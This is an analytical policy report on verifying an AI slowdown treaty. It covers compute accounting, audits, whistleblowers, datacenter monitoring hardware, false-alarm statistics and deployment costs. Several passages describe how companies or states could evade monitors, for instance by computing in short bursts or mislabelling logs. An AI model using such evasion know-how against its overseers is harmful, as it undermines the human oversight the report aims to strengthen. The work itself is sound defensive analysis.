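Sorting the jobs is harder than weighting them. Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. The category includes training stronger models, preparing data, running experiments on algorithms, and using existing models to help with any of these. AI software and people would split the sorting. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains through permitted work.

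The company also estimates how much of its computing stood idle, including spare chips, machines out of service and racks not yet in use. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples. Without a slowdown, 66% of a company's computing goes to capabilities, including 2% for answering customers whose conversations the company later uses for training. With a slowdown, 20% goes to capabilities, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

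Along with the totals, the company would publish its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An auditor or the company would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

### Missing entries, wrong labels and wrong quantities

Dean and Larsen judge that this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because the slowdown would pressure companies to cheat. A company gains little by misreporting its research when it faces no cap, but under a cap, every hour of research it hides gives it an advantage over rivals that comply.

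An account can be wrong because entries are missing. Lifland divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible computing matches the claimed allocation and checking that there is no hidden computing elsewhere. Sampling the log helps only with the first check, because it cannot find missing entries, just as sampling a chip registry cannot find unregistered chips. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start from evidence outside the log, such as chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, and check whether the log accounts for all of it.

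The auditor would need more than a developer's ownership records, because the computing a developer uses differs from what it owns. Some developers mainly rent from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the auditor would need those companies' records as well as the developer's. Public figures can provide a rough check. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its datacenters, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If a log accounted for only a million, OpenAI would need to explain the gap, but capacity alone does not show how many hours the chips ran.

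Entries can also have the wrong label. Suppose the example company logs 110,000 hours as safety and other non-capabilities research, but 60,000 of those hours went to capabilities. A random sample of 30 projects from that category, weighted by computing, would almost certainly include some of the mislabelled work, but the auditor would have to recognise it from the company's own description. Even if the auditor spots a disguised project only one time in ten, the sample has about an 81% chance of exposing at least one. Auditors should sample every category, because a sample of research projects would miss the same 60,000 hours if the company had logged them as answers to customers.

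Honest people will also disagree about whether to label some work as safety or capabilities. A tool that helps researchers understand a model's mistakes may make the next model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen's rule would count it as capabilities work, but the team that built it may sincerely see it as safety work.

Finally, a company could log a job under the right label but with the wrong quantity, by recording too few hours or using a misleading conversion rate. Auditors can check the entries against records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, though the company controls that software too. Power readings would be more independent, but even Lucid Computing's target for them allows an error of up to 10%.

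Dean and Larsen expect some false reports to come from executives who lie and others from staff who deceive their leadership. They still see value in making the chief executive publish a figure, because a chief executive who is liable for it will want to check it internally. They suggest first including the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a quarter of the assumed price of one GB200 rack. A fine that small would not deter a company that expected to gain a lead in AI. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosure to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting, as soon as possible.

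### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. Their estimate rests on argument, and nobody has built the system, so the figure should carry much less weight than an error rate measured in a trial.

Any such estimate has to combine the errors from missing entries, wrong labels and wrong quantities. Suppose each could be off by 2% of the company's computing. If the errors were honest and unrelated, they would partly cancel out and typically total about 3.5%. A cheater would push them all in the same direction, for a total of 6%. An error rate measured at companies with no reason to cheat would therefore be too low for a company under a cap.

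Dean and Larsen's headline figure also doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of. In the example, all computing comes to 1,000,000 GPU-hours, and 6% of that is 60,000. The company reports 200,000 hours of capabilities research, but the true figure could be from 140,000 to 260,000, or 14% to 26% of the total. If the extra 60,000 hours are missing from the log, the total is also too low, and the true share is 260,000 out of 1,060,000, or 24.5%.

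If the 6% applies only to the capabilities category, the error is 12,000 hours and the true share is between 18.8% and 21.2%. The table shows both readings for Dean and Larsen's two hypothetical disclosures and for a company that reports exactly 15%.

| Reported share for capabilities | True share if the error is 6% of all computing | True share if the error is 6% of the category |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 60% to 72% | 62.0% to 70.0% |
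| 20% | 14% to 26% | 18.8% to 21.2% |
| 15% | 9% to 21% | 14.1% to 15.9% |

On either reading of the 6% error, an auditor could confirm that a company had cut its capabilities research from 66% to about 20%. Enforcing a 15% cap is harder. If the error is 6% of all computing, a company that reports 15% could be doing 40% more capabilities research than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the category, the company could be doing at most 6% more than the cap allows, which would probably be tolerable.

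A small percentage can also be a large amount of computing. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 6% of all computing equals the output of 102,000 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly nine times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Even a 6% error in a category that uses 20% of the company's computing equals about 20,000 H100s, the size of the hidden fleet considered earlier. Company accounts with a 6% error could therefore support a general slowdown, but could not by themselves enforce the reference agreement's ban on undeclared training.

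A cap on research as a share of a company's computing also allows more research as the company grows. If its computing multiplies by 2.6 in a year, as the world's capacity recently did, 15% of the new total equals 39% of the old one. An agreement meant to limit research would have to cap the hours of computing spent on it as well as the percentage.

### What outsiders can demand in December 2026

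No pledge or law yet seems to give outsiders a right to see a company's complete compute log. Existing arrangements cover safety practices or individual models, and most are voluntary.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators. The pledge was for "employee-like access", which could include compute logs, since engineers need to see which jobs are running. But access to some records is not a full audit, and even an evaluator who can open any log still has to establish that there are no chips the logs leave out.

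Companies may also give evaluators less access than they pledged. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the commitments but judged in December that the companies were not giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. An auditor of compute accounts would face the same resistance, because a competitor could learn from the log which research a company considers worth running on its chips.

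The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed in September 2026, has no legal force. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines its wording from the viewpoint of someone who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, including internal controls and an external auditor, but neither word creates an enforceable duty. They do say that they "will" meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could produce a common format for compute logs, but the accord does not require a company to show its auditor any logs.

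The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. The documents must cover the computing used to train a model. As *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

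That total covers a single model, whereas Dean and Larsen want to know how a company divides all its computing. The 200,000 hours in the example come to about 3 × 10²³ operations. Even if the company put that much into one model every two weeks, it would take about 16 months to reach the EU's threshold. If it spent the hours on many small experiments instead, those hours might never count towards any model's total.

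An Illinois law will require audits from 2028, a year after Larsen and Dean want their cap to begin. It would help check companies' accounts of their computing only if auditors could compare the full list of jobs with the full stock of chips. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to give notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. These duties, which Fist, Khan and colleagues describe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, do not include a general account of a company's computing.

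Fist and colleagues note that companies have no legal duty to disclose most of what outsiders would need to know about the automation of AI research. They want companies to publish more of it, but would legally require public disclosure only for risk management. Compute accounts would therefore probably be voluntary, whereas Dean and Larsen want false accounts to carry legal penalties. The disagreement matters because companies with something to hide are the least likely to disclose voluntarily.

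Independent auditing of AI companies is developing as a field, but much of it does not check companies' compute accounts. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices. A company could pass such an assessment and still leave jobs out of its log. Demand for compute accounts may grow if Amodei's November proposals become law, since they include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Lifland's argument about unmonitored chips applies to such limits too.

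Even a thorough auditor has to insist on consequences. In the same commentary, thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and asks who would choose the auditors. Compute accounts are easier to audit than risk reports because an auditor can compare hours with chips and electricity, while the quality of a risk assessment is largely a matter of judgement. But that advantage disappears if the company chooses which chips to disclose.

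### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees may know about chips or jobs that the company has left out of its log. An auditor could interview randomly chosen staff in private, ask which large jobs they worked on in the past month, and check whether those jobs appear in the log. This may reveal missing entries, which an auditor cannot find by sampling the log alone.

Interviews work better if staff can also come forward on their own initiative. They need a channel outside the company, and protection against dismissal and lawsuits if they use it. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. An employee who revealed that a compute figure was false might not be protected unless the figure was part of the company's published framework. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass whistleblower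 protections as well.

A hidden project is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person decides independently whether to report it, and *r* is the chance that any one of them does, the formula for sampling devices also gives the chance that at least one person reports it. With 50 people and an *r* of 5%, the auditor has a 92% chance of hearing about the project. With five people, the chance is 23%. The formula overstates these chances because colleagues who believe in a project or fear the same manager will tend to stay silent together. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so an auditor should treat a tip as a reason to look at particular machines and records.

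Checks that rely on people could begin before any of the hardware is ready, because a company can admit evaluators, open its logs and set up a reporting channel without changing its chips. Some insiders are willing to take a public position. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues takes less courage than reporting one's own employer. Contact with outsiders is also already sensitive, and in October 2026 OpenAI was at the centre of a dispute over staff who had dealt with outside evaluators. Companies and evaluators would benefit from agreeing in writing, before the first interview, what employees may discuss and with whom.

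Automation may weaken this source of evidence. The July letter claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, a secret project may need five people instead of 50. Dean and Larsen's links between agents and the jobs they launch would matter more, because fewer people could reconstruct what happened.

Between rival states, the main difficulty is that people are afraid to speak. A government that imprisons informants or threatens their families can reduce *r* to almost nothing. If each of the 50 people has a 0.1% chance of speaking, the verifier has only a 5% chance of hearing about the project. The government can also choose staff for their loyalty and rehearse with them what they will tell inspectors.

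UN inspectors in Iraq faced this problem despite strong formal rights. In 2002, the Security Council allowed them to interview anyone in private and to take people and their families abroad for interviews. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the people his team had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons in the country, so the witnesses' reluctance had been poor evidence of whether Iraq was hiding any.

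In the reference case, relying on insiders could also favour the more repressive state. If employees in one country can talk to journalists, courts and foreign inspectors while employees in the other cannot, the first state's violations are much more likely to come out. That state would have little reason to accept a treaty that depended on such evidence. Neither state would be satisfied with an auditor appointed by its rival's government, since that government may be helping its companies cheat. Company audits could start the record-keeping at home, but each state would want its own inspectors to check the logs against the chips.

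## Going from a prototype to every large site

To check company logs against the chips, inspectors need equipment that works at a full-size site, but most of it exists only on paper or on a few laboratory machines. The table places each part of the system on the five-stage readiness scale, from a design on paper to enforceable monitoring.

| Part | Stage | Best demonstration | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
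| Chip registry | Design | Nvidia's location software, on over 100,000 GPUs | Two independent counts of one country's chips |
| Inspection | Design for AI servers; routine in nuclear plants | IAEA counts and seals | A blind search for devices hidden in servers |
| Side-channel defense | Design | 39 dB of noise subtracted on ordinary radios | Leak measurements on one complete enclosure |
| Network taps | Design | A simulation at 39 Mbit/s | One gateway at 100 Gbit/s with both sides' hardware |
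| Power sensing | Bench prototype | 188 bursts of training caught on one GPU | A busy rack with a shared supply |
| Recomputation | Bench prototype | An exact match on part of a 4-billion-weight model | A leading model on a live service |
| Secure evaluation | Design | Yes-or-no checks of nuclear warheads (CIVET) | Three clusters that rerun one request |
| Audited reports | Design | Outside evaluators inside AI companies | A full audit of one company's log |

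No part of the monitoring system seems to have completed an adversarially tested pilot in an AI datacenter. The prototypes are also less ready than they look, because each part depends on others. A rerun proves little unless a trustworthy tap recorded the original work, and the tap's record proves little if data can leave by another path. Engineers would therefore learn more from building a crude version of the whole system than from perfecting one part. Cankaya reports that people at a Berkeley workshop on AI verification mostly agreed on such a minimum version, which would combine declared jobs, retrofitted monitors and a secure evaluation cluster.

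### The cost of monitoring one very large site

The reference site is small by current standards. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists the largest AI datacenter in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly fifty times the reference site's demand.

How many racks that could supply depends on how much power each one draws. Lupa.cz's *Jak stavět AI datová centra*, an article quoting an expert from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, gives 132 kilowatts for a GB200 rack. Nvidia's figure of 1.2 megawatts for eight racks implies 150 kilowatts each. At 140 kilowatts, a round number between the two, the site could run about 6,760 racks. That is 845 scalable units with 487,000 GPUs, worth $27 billion at $4 million a rack.

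The true count may be lower because cooling also uses power. Gadget's *Build an AI factory without blowing a fuse* describes a design in which the whole site draws about 1.12 times as much power as its computers. If the 946 megawatts include cooling, that ratio leaves enough for about 6,030 racks. The same design allows up to 246 kilowatts for each of AMD's Helios racks, so a site that used them would have fewer than 4,000.

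The next table estimates what it would take to monitor 845 units that only serve users. The side-channel figure is scaled up from MIRI's estimate for one unit. The other figures rest on rough assumptions, which need replacing with suppliers' prices and measurements from a pilot.

| Item | Main assumption | Cost for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Side-channel parts | $35,000 to $150,000 per unit | $30 million to $127 million |
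| Network taps | Four links per unit at $48,000 each | $162 million |
| Power sensors | One per GPU at $200 | $97 million |
| Secure evaluation | Three racks at $4 million | $12 million |
| Downtime during installation | Two days per unit; racks last four years | $37 million |
| Inspectors and guards | 148 people at $200,000 a year | $30 million a year |
| Stored records | All traffic, on drives at €500 each | €550 million a year |

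The first five items total $338 million to $435 million, or 1.3% to 1.6% of the price of the racks. That is within the 10% that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists as acceptable, but above the 1% it lists as ideal. Storage could cost more than all the equipment if the prover keeps every byte. Keeping only the tokens, at four bytes each, would reduce that cost to about €11 million a year.

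The number of taps is particularly uncertain because it is still unclear how much traffic crosses the boundary of an AI datacenter. Sending answers to users should take about 9 gigabits a second per unit, but administrators' log-ins and file transfers use the same cables. In estimating the cost of taps, Cankaya assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the user traffic. Four links of 400 gigabits a second could carry about 170 times the user traffic.

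The $48,000 for each link covers six reconfigurable chips at $4,000 each, plus an equal amount for boards, optics and housings. Three of the chips would compute the verifier's hashes, one would cross-check them for the prover, and two would clean the traffic. The site would need 3,380 of these links. One of the best precedents, the German stock exchange's installation in Frankfurt, uses 60 devices.

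Monitoring a large training run would be far more expensive. If each of the 487,000 GPUs has its own link to the compute fabric, tapping every link at $48,000 would cost about $23 billion, almost as much as the racks. The verifier would instead have to split the light from many links and record a random few at a time, without the prover knowing which. Cankaya suggests the same method for training runs that span several datacenters, but expects that very large sites will make multi-site runs unnecessary. Nobody has yet shown that simple splitters work reliably on these faster links under realistic conditions.

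### Inspectors, guards and repair crews

Staffing depends on how often inspectors visit and how many doors they have to watch. Suppose two inspectors need half a day to count the racks in one unit, trace its cables and walk around the enclosure with a meter. Checking all 845 units takes 845 inspector-days, or 3,380 a year if repeated every quarter. Opening 299 randomly chosen servers each quarter, at one inspector-day per server, adds about 1,200 a year. If each inspector works 200 days a year, the site needs 23 inspectors.

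Someone would also have to watch repairs. Each rack has 18 servers, so the site has about 122,000. If one in ten needs a repair each year and each repair has to be watched for two hours, that occupies another 15 people. Guards would be the largest group. Staffing one post around the clock takes five to six people, so twenty posts need about 110. If each state insisted on its own guard at every post, the site's total staff would rise from 148 to about 260.

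These numbers leave out X-ray laboratories and managers, and the repair rate is a guess that a pilot would soon improve. The rate matters because each repair needs a witness. An expensive server stays switched off if the witness is late, and an unwatched repair breaks the chain of evidence.

Random sampling costs proportionally less at large sites. Destroying 299 racks would cost more than twice the value of the reference site, but only 4.4% of the value of this one. The number of reruns does not grow with the site either, since about 3,000 still rule out a 0.1% share of false records with 95% confidence. However, 0.1% of capacity equals 487 GPUs at this site, compared with nine at the reference site. A verifier therefore has to check more records at larger sites to rule out a hidden job of a given size.

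The same assumptions allow a rough worldwide estimate. If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100s, the site has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A world stock of 50 million would fill about 41 such sites. Equipping them would cost $14 billion to $18 billion, and staffing them would take about 6,000 inspectors and guards. The staffing figure is probably too low, because much of the stock is in smaller buildings that each need their own perimeter.

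### Eleven thousand false alarms an hour

In a laboratory test on one GPU, Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, and the 487,000 GPUs at the large site would produce more than 55,000.

One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If false alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per GPU in about 350 hours to one in 1.6 hours. For 100,000 GPUs, that is 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour. The GPU was also idle for most of the test, so the rate at a busy site could be lower or much higher.

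If inspectors can investigate ten alarms a day across 100,000 GPUs, each GPU can raise a false alarm only once every 240,000 hours (27 years) on average. That is about 27,000 times less often than in Kimpson's test.

If the verifier acts on an alarm only when the same GPU has raised another in the past hour, the 11,400 false alarms fall to about 1,200. Requiring three alarms in an hour reduces them to about 70. These figures again assume that false alarms are independent, but a worn-out fan or an unusual program may cause repeated false alarms on the same GPU.

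If monitors wait for repeated alarms before responding, a cheater can compute in short bursts. One four-minute burst an hour on each of 100,000 GPUs would equal the output of about 6,700 GPUs working full time, and no single GPU would raise enough alarms to attract attention.

The verifier can counter this by also watching the total number of alarms, which would jump from 11,400 to more than 100,000. A careful cheater would add only as many alarms as could pass for normal variation. If the false-alarm rate is steady, about 200 extra alarms an hour would be hard to notice, and they could hide the work of 13 GPUs. If the rate drifts by 10% from day to day, the cheater could hide the work of about 76 GPUs. A stable false-alarm rate may therefore be almost as valuable as a low one.

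Large training runs are also easier to detect because they start on many chips at once. At a rate of 11,400 false alarms an hour, about 16 would begin in any five seconds, while a run on 1,000 GPUs would trigger nearly 1,000 alarms in a similar time. Independent faults would almost never trigger a rule that required at least 100 simultaneous alarms. But the rule would miss runs on fewer than 100 GPUs, and legitimate events such as a software update could still trigger thousands of monitors together.

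Combining different sensors involves a similar tradeoff between false alarms and missed violations. If a second sensor wrongly confirms only 1% of the power monitor's false alarms, requiring both to agree reduces them from 11,400 an hour to 114. But if each sensor catches 90% of real violations and their misses are independent, both will detect only 81% of violations. Acting when either sensor raises an alarm would catch 99%, but inspectors would have to handle the false alarms from both. Requiring agreement also removes fewer false alarms if one cause, such as a dip in the power supply, disturbs both sensors.

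Even 114 alarms an hour is far too many for inspectors, so computers would have to screen them first. They could rerun the work declared for that GPU in that minute, but this helps only if any was declared. Kimpson's false alarm did not come during inference, so there may have been nothing to rerun. In that case, checking that the GPU's memory held no hidden model would be more useful.

In the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one critic argued that recording the work looks like an engineering problem, but could not see what anyone would build to determine who was at fault. Measuring how often honest sites cause alarms would only partly answer this objection, by showing how easily a cheater could pass off violations as false alarms.

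### Who is building the equipment

The field is small, and figures for its staff and budgets are scarce. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a report for TIME, describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. About 40 people attended the Berkeley workshop, initiated by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In May 2026, a broader meeting on how outsiders can gather evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

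Amodo Design does much of the practical engineering. It has compared how much light different tap technologies leave in the fiber, how reliable they are and how much delay they add. It is now testing whether passive splitters work on the fast links inside AI clusters.

Amodo has also built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit how much data a single server can exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see its success as further evidence that limiting connections between chips is a workable way to allow inference while blocking large training runs. The design could avoid some of the work of recording and checking traffic, but the verifier would still have to ensure that the prover could not change the limit.

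MIRI's team has mostly produced designs and small experiments. In 2026 it published the side-channel survey and the traffic tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin. In June it published the system overview, a working paper meant to expose disagreements among researchers about what to build. Lucid Computing has not yet reported results from its test on sixteen GPUs. TamperSec, which works on hardware security, also sent people to the Berkeley workshop.

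Government support is harder to trace. A government-funded institute is hosting Lucid's test. Fortune (2026) reports that AI company staff used their July letter to ask Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. But their request does not fund any engineers, and they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Lack of money is a poor reason to delay the first prototypes. If the "small team" that would build a demonstration gateway were five engineers working for six months at $250,000 each a year, their salaries would total about $625,000, or 0.4% of the estimated cost of taps for the one large site. Cankaya considers the field so small that one person with the right skills could make a difference. The field needs specialists in reconfigurable chips, optics and high-speed trading hardware, as well as people who have worked on arms-control treaties.

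### From a specification to a working site

Engineers would have to complete six steps: specification, prototype, red-teaming, pilot, manufacture and installation. Some can overlap, but ordering thousands of devices before anyone has attacked a prototype risks buying equipment that a rival can fool.

**Specification.** Both sides need to agree on what each device does, how large a monitored unit is and how much data leakage to allow. MIRI's side-channel survey took three weeks, so a first draft can be quick, but agreeing on the details would take longer. The system overview leaves open how to install taps securely, how to power them, and which alarm channel both sides could trust if their processors disagree. There seems to be no published time estimate for this step alone.

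**Prototype.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months without an emergency program. Programmable network cards would make the first experiments easier, while reconfigurable chips would be closer to the security a treaty needs. One missing part is a traffic cleaner built into the circuits of such a chip. The most advanced cleaner that Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammed commercial switch, which offers more places to hide an attack.

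**Red-teaming.** A hired red team would try to run an undeclared job and get its results out. The team should be allowed to alter servers in advance, and the monitor operators should not know when it will attack. If the operators catch 29 realistic attacks in a row, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90% of attacks of that kind. Each new type of attack needs its own trials.

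If both sides red-team the monitor, a state that finds a way to fool it may prefer to keep the weakness secret for later use. But its rival might find the same weakness and use it to cheat in its own datacenters, so each state also has a reason to get weaknesses fixed. Rewarding independent teams for every weakness they publish would reduce the reliance on either government's honesty. Assembling a Chinese team with the right background would also take time, since Cankaya reports that mainland China has essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties.

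**Pilot.** Lucid has planned 18 months for its test, again without emergency funding. Sixteen GPUs are enough to reveal serious design errors but not to measure a very low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 240,000 GPU-hours, a pilot has to record 720,000 GPU-hours of honest work without a false alarm. That would take sixteen GPUs more than five years, while a single scalable unit of 576 GPUs could do it in 52 days.

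A treaty pilot should therefore cover at least one full unit with real users, real repairs and the complete enclosure. Inspectors from both states would run the checks, and the red team would insert hidden jobs during normal operation. Each false alarm would restart the count or force a longer test, so the first attempt would probably take much longer than 52 days.

**Manufacture.** The system overview calls for all parts to come from existing supply chains that can expand quickly. Power filters do not yet meet this requirement. The large site would need about 54,000 of them, and manufacturers assemble comparable filters mostly by hand. If each takes four hours, assembling the filters for that site alone would occupy 135 workers for a year. Cankaya lists manufacturing secure taps at scale as a major uncertainty. Nobody seems to have published a time estimate for producing either part.

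**Installation.** The overview sets designers a target of deployment within weeks or months, but the target isn't based on a trial. Suppose a crew needs five working days to enclose and connect one unit. Ten crews would take about 420 working days to equip all 845 units, and fifty crews would take about 85. Inspectors from both sides would have to watch the work, because a device hidden during installation could defeat every later check.

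If the pilot takes as long as Lucid's, the prototype and pilot estimates add up to about two years before mass production begins. This matches the most optimistic estimate in the UN brief, while Harack and colleagues allow five years. The tens of millions of dollars in the brief's estimate might pay for development, but not for the equipment at even one site of this size.

### What money and AI can speed up

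Money helps most where people can work in parallel. Several teams could build competing gateways, and governments could order filters before the pilot ends, even though they might have to scrap some. More crews would shorten installation, up to the point where they get in one another's way or take too many servers offline at once.

A larger pilot also collects hours faster: with 10,000 GPUs, it could record 720,000 GPU-hours in three days. But three days would not include a summer heatwave, a major software update or a year of wear on the fans. Finding the faults these cause requires a test long enough for them to appear. Extra money also does little to help two governments trust a new team of guards sooner.

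AI systems can already help draft circuit designs, write test software and adapt the emulators used for exact reruns to new chips. They might also screen alarms. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude used measurements of power, temperature and memory use to classify a machine as training or answering requests. A verifier would have to test such a system against provers who tamper with the measurements before relying on it.

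Even if AI speeds up design, each state would still want people it trusts to check the AI system's work independently. The red team can use the same AI tools to look for weaknesses, so every major improvement in those tools is a reason to repeat the attacks.

New hardware would also arrive during these steps. According to Lupa.cz, a typical Nvidia rack drew about 25 kilowatts in 2022, a GB200 rack draws 132, and the newest designs are expected to draw around 240. A filter sized for one generation may be too small for the next, and the enclosure will have more heat to remove. A power sensor's baseline or an emulator for exact reruns may also stop working when the chip changes.

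Software changes more often than hardware. The commenter who questioned the overview's approach to attribution also argued that operators would have to freeze all their software or keep revalidating it forever, and that this burden would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. After Cankaya pointed to the evidence for exact reruns of inference, the commenter dropped the objection for inference but kept it for training. Even for inference, each site would need staff to test every important update before it goes live, and a fallback for security fixes that cannot wait for testing.

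## When an international agreement could be enforced

Inspectors cannot use monitoring equipment at a rival's datacenters until both governments let them in, even if the equipment is ready. People often confuse three dates: when states could sign an agreement, when they could detect violations, and when they could act on what they detect.

Years can pass between these dates. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons program. The convention had no inspectors to look for it. The sensors for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty picked up all six North Korean nuclear tests, but the treaty has never entered into force, so no member can demand an on-site inspection. IAEA inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in North Korea in 1992, but the UN Security Council did not impose major sanctions until the country tested a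 bomb in 2006.

| Date | Law | Institutions | Access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Authority to negotiate; approval by legislatures, unless leaders act alone | Negotiating teams that include engineers | None, except for trial visits |
| Detection | National laws that make companies declare their chips and admit inspectors | A trained inspectorate with laboratories and secure communications | Entry to sites, power records, and permission to install and maintain monitors |
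| Action | An agreed definition of a violation, with deadlines and penalties | A body that can rule on evidence, or rules that work without one | Short-notice return visits, and the right to keep evidence |

Signing an agreement needs the least preparation. A US president can make an executive agreement alone, although the next president can abandon it. A formal treaty lasts longer but needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

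Gaining access to AI datacenters can take much longer, because private companies own most of them. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but Congress passed the law that let inspectors into private chemical plants only in 1998. Inspectors first visited an American company's plant in 2000, more than seven years after the signing. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and an AI agreement would probably need a much narrower exception to be worth signing. China would have to make exceptions to its laws on state secrets and data exports.

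### What each kind of agreement needs

The detection date depends mostly on what the agreement forbids. Every agreement in this table except the promise to report incidents also needs a chip registry and a search for undeclared sites.

| Agreement | Equipment | Could checks start within a year of signing? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | A staffed communication line | Yes | A state can stay silent |
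| Switch off large sites | Inspectors, seals, power meters, satellites | Yes | Small or hidden sites |
| Keep serving users, but unplug the cables between groups of chips | The same, plus regular cable checks | Probably | Small training runs, and training that communicates rarely |
| Allow inference but no training | Traffic limits or taps, side-channel defences, power sensors | No | Reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference |
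| Allow only approved models | All of the above, plus recomputation and secure evaluation | No | Hidden work that the accounting misses |
| Ban particular uses | All of the above, plus software that judges the meaning of text | No | Rare misuse |

A shutdown is much easier to check than a rule about workloads. One rack draws about 150 kilowatts, which is less than 1% of the reference site's demand on a normal day but would be conspicuous if only the lights and security systems were running. Seals also work better at an idle site, because technicians have no failed parts to replace and so no reason to open the racks. Inspectors need no access to weights or conversations, but they have to look for generators and batteries that would bypass the meter, and count the chips often enough to notice if someone moves them to another building.

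Once the chips are running, the verifier also has to monitor the workload, and a ban on particular uses is the hardest rule to check. Yet American and Chinese presidents have already agreed on such limits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after their meeting that they had agreed AI should not take major military action autonomously. None of the equipment designed for datacenters could check either commitment. The software might run on a ship or an aircraft, and an inspector would have to know whether an officer made the decision or just approved the machine's recommendation.

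### Switching the datacenters off and on again

No tested monitor can reliably distinguish training from inference at a large site. Some therefore argue that if the two states agreed today to a strict pause on all large training runs, they would have to switch the datacenters off. The states would then allow sites back on as monitoring tools became ready, starting with those that only serve users.

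Keeping the sites off while engineers develop the monitors gives both sides a reason to finish the monitors and let inspectors install them, because every month of delay costs them money. If the sites stay on, a cheater can use the years of development to train.

Cost is also the main objection to a shutdown. At $4 million a rack and a working life of four years, a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents loses about $760 million in value a day, whether or not the chips are running. A two-year shutdown, which matches the most optimistic estimates for developing the monitors, would waste about $550 billion of hardware, not counting lost revenue or the harm to hospitals and businesses that rely on AI. Most of the loss would fall on the United States. If it holds 72% of the chips and China 10%, based on Epoch AI's figures, each idle day would cost the United States about $550 million and China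 $76 million.

Losses on this scale could also lead governments to accept monitors that nobody had properly tested against attacks. To guard against this, the agreement could set a test in advance, such as catching 29 realistic attacks in a row, and let a site reopen automatically once its monitors pass. If reopening instead required the other state's approval, either state could keep its rival's datacenters closed by withholding it.

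Some writers think AI development can be slowed without a shutdown. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside datacenter staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That may well be true of a company whose employees can speak freely, but the argument is less convincing for a state that chooses the employees, writes the software and controls what appears on the inspectors' screens.

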